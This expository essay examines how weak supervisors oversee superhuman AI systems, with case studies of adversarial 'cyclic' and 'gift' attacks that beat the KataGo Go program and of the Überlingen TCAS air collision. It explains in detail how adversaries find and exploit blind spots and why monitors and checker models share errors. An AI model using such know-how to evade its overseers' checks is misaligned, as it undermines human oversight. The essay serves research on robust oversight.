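# Supervising Narrow Superhuman AI Systems in Critical Domains

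## Why the errors of a superhuman system are hard to catch

A narrow superhuman system is a computer system that does one kind of task far better than human experts, regardless of its other abilities. Examples include programs that play the board game Go, forecast hurricanes, steer aircraft clear of each other or prove theorems. Organisations adopt such systems because they outperform people, and then usually appoint a person to supervise them. That person is a weak supervisor, meaning a person or model less able at the task than the system it supervises. A weak supervisor often cannot tell a good output from a bad one, and in some fields a bad output can be a catastrophic error, meaning one whose harm is very large and cannot be undone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that a system is overseen by the same people whose imperfections it is meant to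 overcome.

"Narrow" describes where a system outdoes people. It has nothing to do with how engineers built it. A collision-avoidance program that can do nothing else qualifies, and so does a general-purpose language model in mathematics, if it proves theorems beyond the reach of expert mathematicians, even if the same model is mediocre at planning a dinner. (Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, used the related phrase "narrowly superhuman" more loosely in a 2021 research proposal.)

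### Three routes to catastrophe

A system that is superhuman on average can still have poor worst-case performance, meaning that it fails badly on some inputs. The danger is greatest with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, such as a storm that develops in a way no recorded storm has. The bad output may look just like the many good ones the supervisor has already seen.

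A flawed program used in a thousand hospitals makes the same mistake on every patient of the same type, perhaps before the hospitals compare results, whereas a poor doctor harms only that doctor's patients. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because their programs' errors can be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent.

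A correct output can also lead to disaster if people use it wrongly. A forecast may correctly give a 10% chance that a hurricane will strike a city, and officials may treat that as an all-clear. Checking the forecast would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the officials' decision.

### The arithmetic of review

The usual remedy for error is to have someone look at each output before it takes effect. Whether this helps depends on three numbers. Let the system err with probability *e*. Let the reviewer correct a wrong output with probability *d* and spoil a right one with probability *f*. A spoiled output is a mistaken override, an override being a supervisor's replacement of the system's output with another decision. The final error rate is then

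*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but introduces errors into 2% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors, and the reviewer fixes 50 of them. The reviewer also introduces errors into 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. That leaves 248 errors, a rate of 2.48%, compared with 1% without review. This reviewer lowers the error rate only if the system errs in more than about 3.8% of cases.

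Some errors do more harm than others, however. If a missed error does 100 units of harm and a wrong override does one, the expected harm per case without review is 0.01 × 100, or 1. With review it is 0.005 × 100 for missed errors plus 0.0198 for wrong overrides, or about 0.52. Review therefore roughly halves the expected harm, even though it more than doubles the number of errors. It reduces expected harm whenever a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override.

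The balance shifts again as the system improves. With the same reviewer and the same costs:

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Expected loss without review | Expected loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 10 | 5.02 |
| 1% | 2.48% | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 2.05% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 2.00% | 0.01 | 0.025 |

Once the system errs less than about once in 2,500 cases, this reviewer does more harm than good, even if a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a wrong override. In some jobs the ratio is lower because a wrong override is itself catastrophic.

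*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors, which raises *d*, but also spoils more good outputs, which raises *f*. Raising *d* while lowering *f* requires better cues or more skill at spotting them, which a weak supervisor lacks.

Experiments mostly support this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Where people were better, the combination beat both. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the pair 69%. On bird pictures, where the AI also scored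 73%, people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think the likely explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

Professionals show the same pattern. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose which advice to overrule no better than chance. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) estimates that the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, at the same release rate. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm and were more likely to use relevant information that it did not have, such as signs of substance abuse.

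These results count against routine review, but they leave open whether review is worthwhile for catching catastrophic errors. An accuracy score treats a missed error and a wrong override as equally bad, whereas the calculation above depends on one being worse than the other.

### Why testing cannot rule out rare disasters

Testing a system beforehand cannot easily replace unreliable review, because showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, since ln 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The statistician Hanley set out this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*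 urges surgeons to apply it before concluding that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes nearly five million. Even a rate of one in a million may not be good enough, because a system that handles a million cases a day would fail about once a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) counts undetected errors as volume times error rate times the share that reviewers miss, so a system that becomes ten times more accurate while its use grows twentyfold produces more undetected errors.

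Engineers knew long before machine learning that very rare failures are hard to find by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a common target for aircraft software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an expected 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

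Less extreme targets are achievable. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million failure-free miles to demonstrate the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported. This figure also follows from the rule of three. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such crashes are more common than deaths, so a reliable comparison takes fewer miles. The evidence is strong but limited to certain roads, because the cars drive only on urban streets mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

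That limit applies to every test. The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one real case in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the system always fails on it. After three million trials without a failure, the bound would put the failure rate below one in a million, but the true rate would be at least a hundred times higher. An opponent who searches for the system's weak spots makes the problem worse, because the inputs in real use are then chosen to defeat it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor accepts that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but argues that miles driven can still add to the confidence already gained from careful design. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues more generally for including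 such prior knowledge in the estimate. How much this helps depends on how well anyone understands the system.

Testing also requires knowing which answers are correct. Sometimes events reveal this, as when a storm makes landfall or a game ends. Otherwise, the tester can judge the answers no better than the weak supervisor can.

### Automation bias and the loss of practice

The calculation of review treated *d* as fixed, but it depends on how hard the reviewer looks, which depends on the system's reputation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides it into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's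 two leading answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

It is less clear how strong the bias is among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies showing it had used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts at their own work found much weaker evidence or none. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is also common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues had 373 people judge statements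 with help from a simulated lie detector. The more confident the detector's judgments were, the further people departed from them. A reviewer may therefore have both a low *d* and a high *f*.

Reviewers miss errors partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. Checking also seems pointless when errors are rare. A reviewer who catches half the errors of a system that is wrong 1% of the time makes one catch in 200 cases; at 0.1%, one in 2,000. If reviewers earn a bonus for each catch, the bonus has to rise tenfold to keep them equally attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that some organisations may rationally prefer a less reliable system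 because it keeps reviewers attentive.

AI reviewers also check less when told that a system rarely makes errors. In a test reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts with a true error rate of 30%. It missed no errors when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed errors in 22.5% of cases.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a deeper version of the problem in chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machine and take over if it failed. Both jobs depend on abilities that operators lose under automation. Manual skill fades without use. Operators learn how the process behaves by running it, and they recall that knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An operator in manual control also keeps track of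 the plant's current state. Some arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a picture of it, which a monitor who must step in suddenly does not have. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

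Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer was put in charge because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good standard by which to reject its decisions, so "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The most successful automated systems seldom need intervention, and may therefore need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge's operators had once been able to do the work themselves, which may never have been true of the person supervising a superhuman system.

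### Three answers

One answer is to let a person decide and to make that person more likely to be right. The bail judges who beat the algorithm suggest that this works when the person knows something relevant that the system does not. Another condition is that checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Trusting the Tool* notes from earlier research that explanations reduce over-reliance in that case and can increase it otherwise. It also helps to have people review only the cases where the system is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated only the cases in which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. They were right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. This method relies on the system's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy, because reviewers never see errors made with high confidence.

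Another answer is to let the machine decide within limits and add a simpler, trusted fallback that takes over when the main system leaves them. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot just stop, so something must stabilise it, and when a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge concluded that if nobody can provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. The limits have to come from a specification, which states exactly what property is to be proved or enforced. Formal verification can then prove mathematically, with the proof checked by computer, that the system or its output meets the specification. The proof does not cover dangers that the specification's writers overlooked.

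The remaining answer is to have another machine check. Many proposals for scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise systems whose outputs they cannot judge unaided, rely on this in some form. Its weak point is correlated errors: errors that two systems, or a system and its checker, make on the same inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers that wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. Both accept the same false claim at the rate

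*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers share an error on 0.5% of false claims. If the better checker's errors all fall among the other's, the figure is 5%. A correlation of 0.3, which is within the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models, gives about 2.5%, five times the independent rate.

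Measured correlations between AI models' errors are high. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, Kim and colleagues found that they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Pairing models from different families doesn't help much either. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, it cut the correlation from 0.36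 to 0.26 but the rate of shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Butler and Finelli likewise found no sound basis for assuming that separately written conventional programs fail independently.

A fallible checker can still catch a system's errors if its own errors fall in different places. In that case, Naito is too sweeping in objecting to all machine checking where the answers are uncertain on the grounds that a fallible verifier needs verifying in turn. An independent check tests an output without sharing the system's data, method or blind spots, and it need not come from a stronger system. If a system errs in 5% of cases, a checker that misses every one of those errors is useless, however well it does elsewhere. A cruder checker that misses a fifth of them cuts the undetected errors to 1% of cases, though it raises more false alarms. People can sometimes provide an independent check. Max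 Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of clinicians and AI models together were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made systematically different mistakes.

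## Go programs and the strategy that beats them

Go is a good game for studying the errors of a superhuman system, because every game has a clear result and a defeat harms nobody. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. This case centres on KataGo, a program that David Wu published in 2019 and that many amateurs and professionals use as a practice partner. Volunteers still train it, and in April 2026 the project announced on its website a new, very strong network.

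### How KataGo plays

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It favours moves that the network rates highly, but also tries some that the search has barely explored. Each step is called a "visit", so more visits mean more looking ahead. KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Training pushed the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its win estimates towards the games' results.

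In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated the strength of the best KataGo network of the time. Without search, it played like a weak professional. With 512 visits a move, its rating was about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human. That gap predicts that KataGo would win about 98 of 100 games. The estimate is indirect because it relies on a chain of matches between programs.

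A more direct test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin had a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points, and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and won the first game after one slight mistake by Shin, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Shin won the other two. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that in the last game he avoided fights, protected his lead and won by 11.5 points. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that KataGo was about two stones better than the best human under those conditions.

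### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's inner workings. It could make only legal moves. A program that always loses learns little, so the researchers started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half of its games, and later raised that threshold to three quarters. By the end it faced KataGo at 131,072 visits a move.

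The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which learned the cyclic attack.

Wang and colleagues describe one such game. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group that, by normal standards, cannot survive. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of connected stones. From move 74 the adversary places stones around the outside of the ring, over more than 100 moves. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring cannot escape. The adversary captures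 the ring, and KataGo loses heavily after having a huge lead. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Although it beats KataGo, the adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked around beginner level on a public server.

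Wu proposes that the network judges whether a group is safe by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, but the network cannot detect this, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement in many positions, even when the inner group remains surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though the double counting is still a hypothesis.

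More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them when given 500,000 visits. Those positions came from games against an earlier adversary. The final adversary had trained against deeper search and set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that this adversary won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion.

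People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on the server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Shin, a far stronger player using ordinary strategy, needed to receive a two-stone handicap.

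Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and others have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs and KataGo tend to misjudge the same ring-shaped groups, so a second Go program would be a poor check on KataGo.

### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack by training new adversaries against each, and all three defences failed. It had seemed likely that a superhuman program could learn to defend against the attack, because a novice can learn to do so in minutes.

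| Target | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, relative to target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
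| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained cyclic | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Different network architecture | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from hand-picked positions containing rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered with further training. After a year of this defence, a new cyclic adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added examples of that attack, and its win rate fell to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger rings and beat the May 2024 network. The extra training took less than 1% of the computation used to train that network.

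They also found the "gift attack", which doesn't use a ring and which *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains with diagrams. KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally recapture at once, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to save a group that had looked dead. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that the repetition rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which this version becomes superhuman, but it did much worse when KataGo used more than about 1,000.

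The second defence automated the contest over nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on. Yet the ninth adversary won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. KataGo had not trained against that version, so a tenth repair might well have stopped it, but the earlier rounds suggest that another adversary would then have got through. All nine adversaries made rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside. These differences barely matter to a human defender, but KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common.

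The third defence tested whether the network's architecture caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might perform poorly on a ring that spans many of them. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. In this case the retrained adversary used more computation than its target, because the new program's training was short.

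A mixed design did better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two kinds of network and tested the result on ring positions. Attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed program's designers did not validate how well it plays.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such traps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the natural alternative, training against a varied population of opponents, in a two-player setting. This generally made programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

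These attacks targeted networks from 2022 to 2024, and the 2026 network may be more resistant. But greater strength alone is no reason to expect that, since the transformer program became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it improved during training.

### Could a weaker player have stepped in?

An amateur could have prevented these defeats. Against a ring attack, an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, even when the person taking over is an amateur.

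This is encouraging for weak supervisors, but the definition helps them a great deal by having an all-knowing observer choose when they take over. A real supervisor would have to find the right moment in a game of 200 or 300 moves, most of them better than the supervisor's own. Someone who overrode KataGo whenever a move looked wrong would probably lose more games than they saved. Reviewing only the positions where KataGo was unsure wouldn't help either, because its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until it is too late.

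A supervisor who knows about the ring attack has a much better chance of catching it, since spotting a large ring takes little skill at Go. But the supervisor knows to look for rings only because an adversary found the attack first, and looking for rings doesn't help detect the gift attack.

Software can sometimes do the checking instead. KataGo already has hand-written code for ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn early and that Go networks often misjudge. A more general option is a solver, which works through every relevant reply to prove whether a group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that such solvers have settled on full-size boards. The proof is an independent check because it does not depend on the network's judgement being right. The method is practical only when the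 solver can confine its search to a small part of the board, which may be difficult with a large ring.

### Does it matter if nobody is attacking?

The adversary needed about a million games to find and refine its strategy, and rings like these are rare in normal play. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's release. One could argue that a system that reads scans or forecasts storms has no opponent steering it towards its weak points, so it should be judged by its average performance.

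That is a fair defence of KataGo as a teacher, but it fails when someone stands to gain from the system's errors. The attacker doesn't need to repeat the compute-heavy search that found the strategy, since Pelrine learned it from game records. A frozen program is even easier to attack, because an attacker can practise on a copy for as long as they like and then use what works.

The defence can also fail without an attacker. A heavily used system will eventually receive rare inputs, and a change in conditions can make them common, as when a forecasting model is used in unprecedented weather. Some of the Go programs' errors came up in ordinary play. The transformer program lost its one game to a professional largely because it misplayed a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which Wu fixed by adding positions by hand.

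Training an adversary can expose a program's errors before they do harm, even where no attack is likely. Ordinary matches are a poor substitute. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the test was run only once per program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that searches directly for situations in which a program blunders, without training an opponent. In games simple enough to solve completely, such as Connect Four, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses an exact solver to judge moves, which distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play without any opponent.

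No such solver exists for full-size Go, and a failed attack there proves little. Tseng and colleagues trained two separate adversaries against a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of repair. At 4,096 visits, the adversaries won 4% and 5% of their games, and further training had stopped helping. The ninth-round adversary won 59% against the same program at the same setting, so a tester who had only the first two results might have wrongly concluded that the repairs had nearly worked.

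## Aircraft collision avoidance

When two airliners are on a collision course, their crews have less than a minute to act, and a mistake can kill everyone on board. International rules require pilots in this situation to follow the on-board collision-avoidance system over an air traffic controller. If the system instructs a pilot to climb while the controller says to descend, the pilot must climb. The rule was introduced after a 2002 collision in which one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller.

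### How TCAS works

Controllers use radar and radio to keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board backup that needs no equipment on the ground. Its computer sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The computer calculates each aircraft's distance from the time its reply takes, and uses a directional antenna to find its bearing. It uses repeated replies to work out how fast the other aircraft is closing in.

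The computer uses this to work out how long remains until the aircraft are closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. With 48 seconds left, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. A recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not yet manoeuvre. With 35 seconds left, if the aircraft would still pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction about climbing or descending, never turning. When both aircraft carry the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Each pilot should respond within five seconds and aim for 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't working, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet a minute or reverse the direction.

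People can't match TCAS at night. In the 2002 collision, the aircraft were closing at about 1,300 km/h, and Germany's BFU concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that neither crew could have avoided the other aircraft by sight. The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS recalculates every second.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, in airspace that Swiss controllers in Zurich managed. One controller was on duty, covering two workstations with separate screens and radio frequencies, while a colleague rested. The controller kept trying to telephone a small airport about a delayed Airbus that needed guidance to land there, but maintenance had shut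 down the main telephone system and the backup was faulty. The controller did not know that the same work had removed the visual collision warning from the radar screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev and controller | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory; the copilot is away from the controls |
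| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend"; the captain obeys within about two seconds |
| 33 | A copilot points out the instruction to climb; the instructor in command replies: "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
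| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic to the right; the Boeing is on the left | |
| 13 | The controller, busy with the Airbus, misses the Boeing's report | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb"; the copilot again points this out | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died.

The controller's instruction reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller then repeated the instruction, which interrupted the crew's discussion and seemed to settle it. The controller also said the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, although it was already descending. The radar had not yet shown the descent, and TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground. The copilot who objected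 had no official role on the flight, and nobody in the cockpit pointed out that the other crew had probably received the opposite advisory.

### Contradictory manuals and a new rule

The BFU blamed the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory, but also examined what had made them likely. Managers in Zurich had known for years that one controller worked alone on quiet nights while the other slept. Nobody had assessed the risks of that practice or of the maintenance done that night. Johnson, who wrote *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, thought the BFU said too little about how to assess such work in advance. Johnson also found that Swiss authorities had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-collisions with similar features.

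The rules on TCAS were inconsistent. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important safeguards against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid, yet it also banned manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere required pilots to follow it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Boeing crew had trained from a clearer American document and practised in a simulator, while the Tupolev crew had no simulator with TCAS and had never received a real advisory.

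Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey a resolution advisory whatever a controller says before, during or after it. ICAO then changed its procedures so that a pilot must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give."

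Controllers were already required to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an advisory. At Überlingen, the report came by radio 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller did not hear it. Flight International reported that the BFU therefore also wanted TCAS to send its advisories to controllers automatically.

### A flaw in the machine

TCAS performed as designed at Überlingen, but its design was flawed. When the Tupolev kept descending, the system could in theory have reversed its instructions and told the Boeing to climb. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two descended at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so they never met it. The designers had included such conditions to keep TCAS from reversing its instructions so often that pilots lost trust in it.

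EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) dates the discovery of the flaw to 2000. A software correction existed before the Überlingen collision. In a later simulation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

The same flaw had already contributed to a near-collision near Yaizu, Japan, in January 2001, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012). One Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had directed it to climb, while another crew descended as TCAS directed. AeroSafety World's *InfoScan* (2008) describes the general pattern, in which two aircraft converge at the same level and a very late instruction from a controller leads one crew to act against the first TCAS advisories. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported eight more European cases over five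 years in which only chance prevented a collision.

A TCAS reversal is needed most when a crew moves against its advisory, but the old conditions for triggering one could block it in that situation. Version 7.1 made reversals easier to trigger. Some pilots had also misread the instruction "adjust vertical speed" and moved the wrong way, so version 7.1 replaced it with "level off". The rule that crews must obey their advisories makes the reversal flaw less dangerous when both aircraft carry TCAS, but it can't help when the other aircraft has none and follows a controller.

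### How engineers computed ACAS X

Engineers designed the logic of TCAS from the geometry of flight paths. For its successor, ACAS X, they specified what can happen and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out which advisories to issue. The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (here, the positions and speeds of the aircraft), actions (the possible advisories), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and penalties. The penalty is enormous for a collision and small for a needless advisory.

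The best action has the lowest expected total cost, counting everything that may follow. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is that cost for action *a* in state *s*, then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

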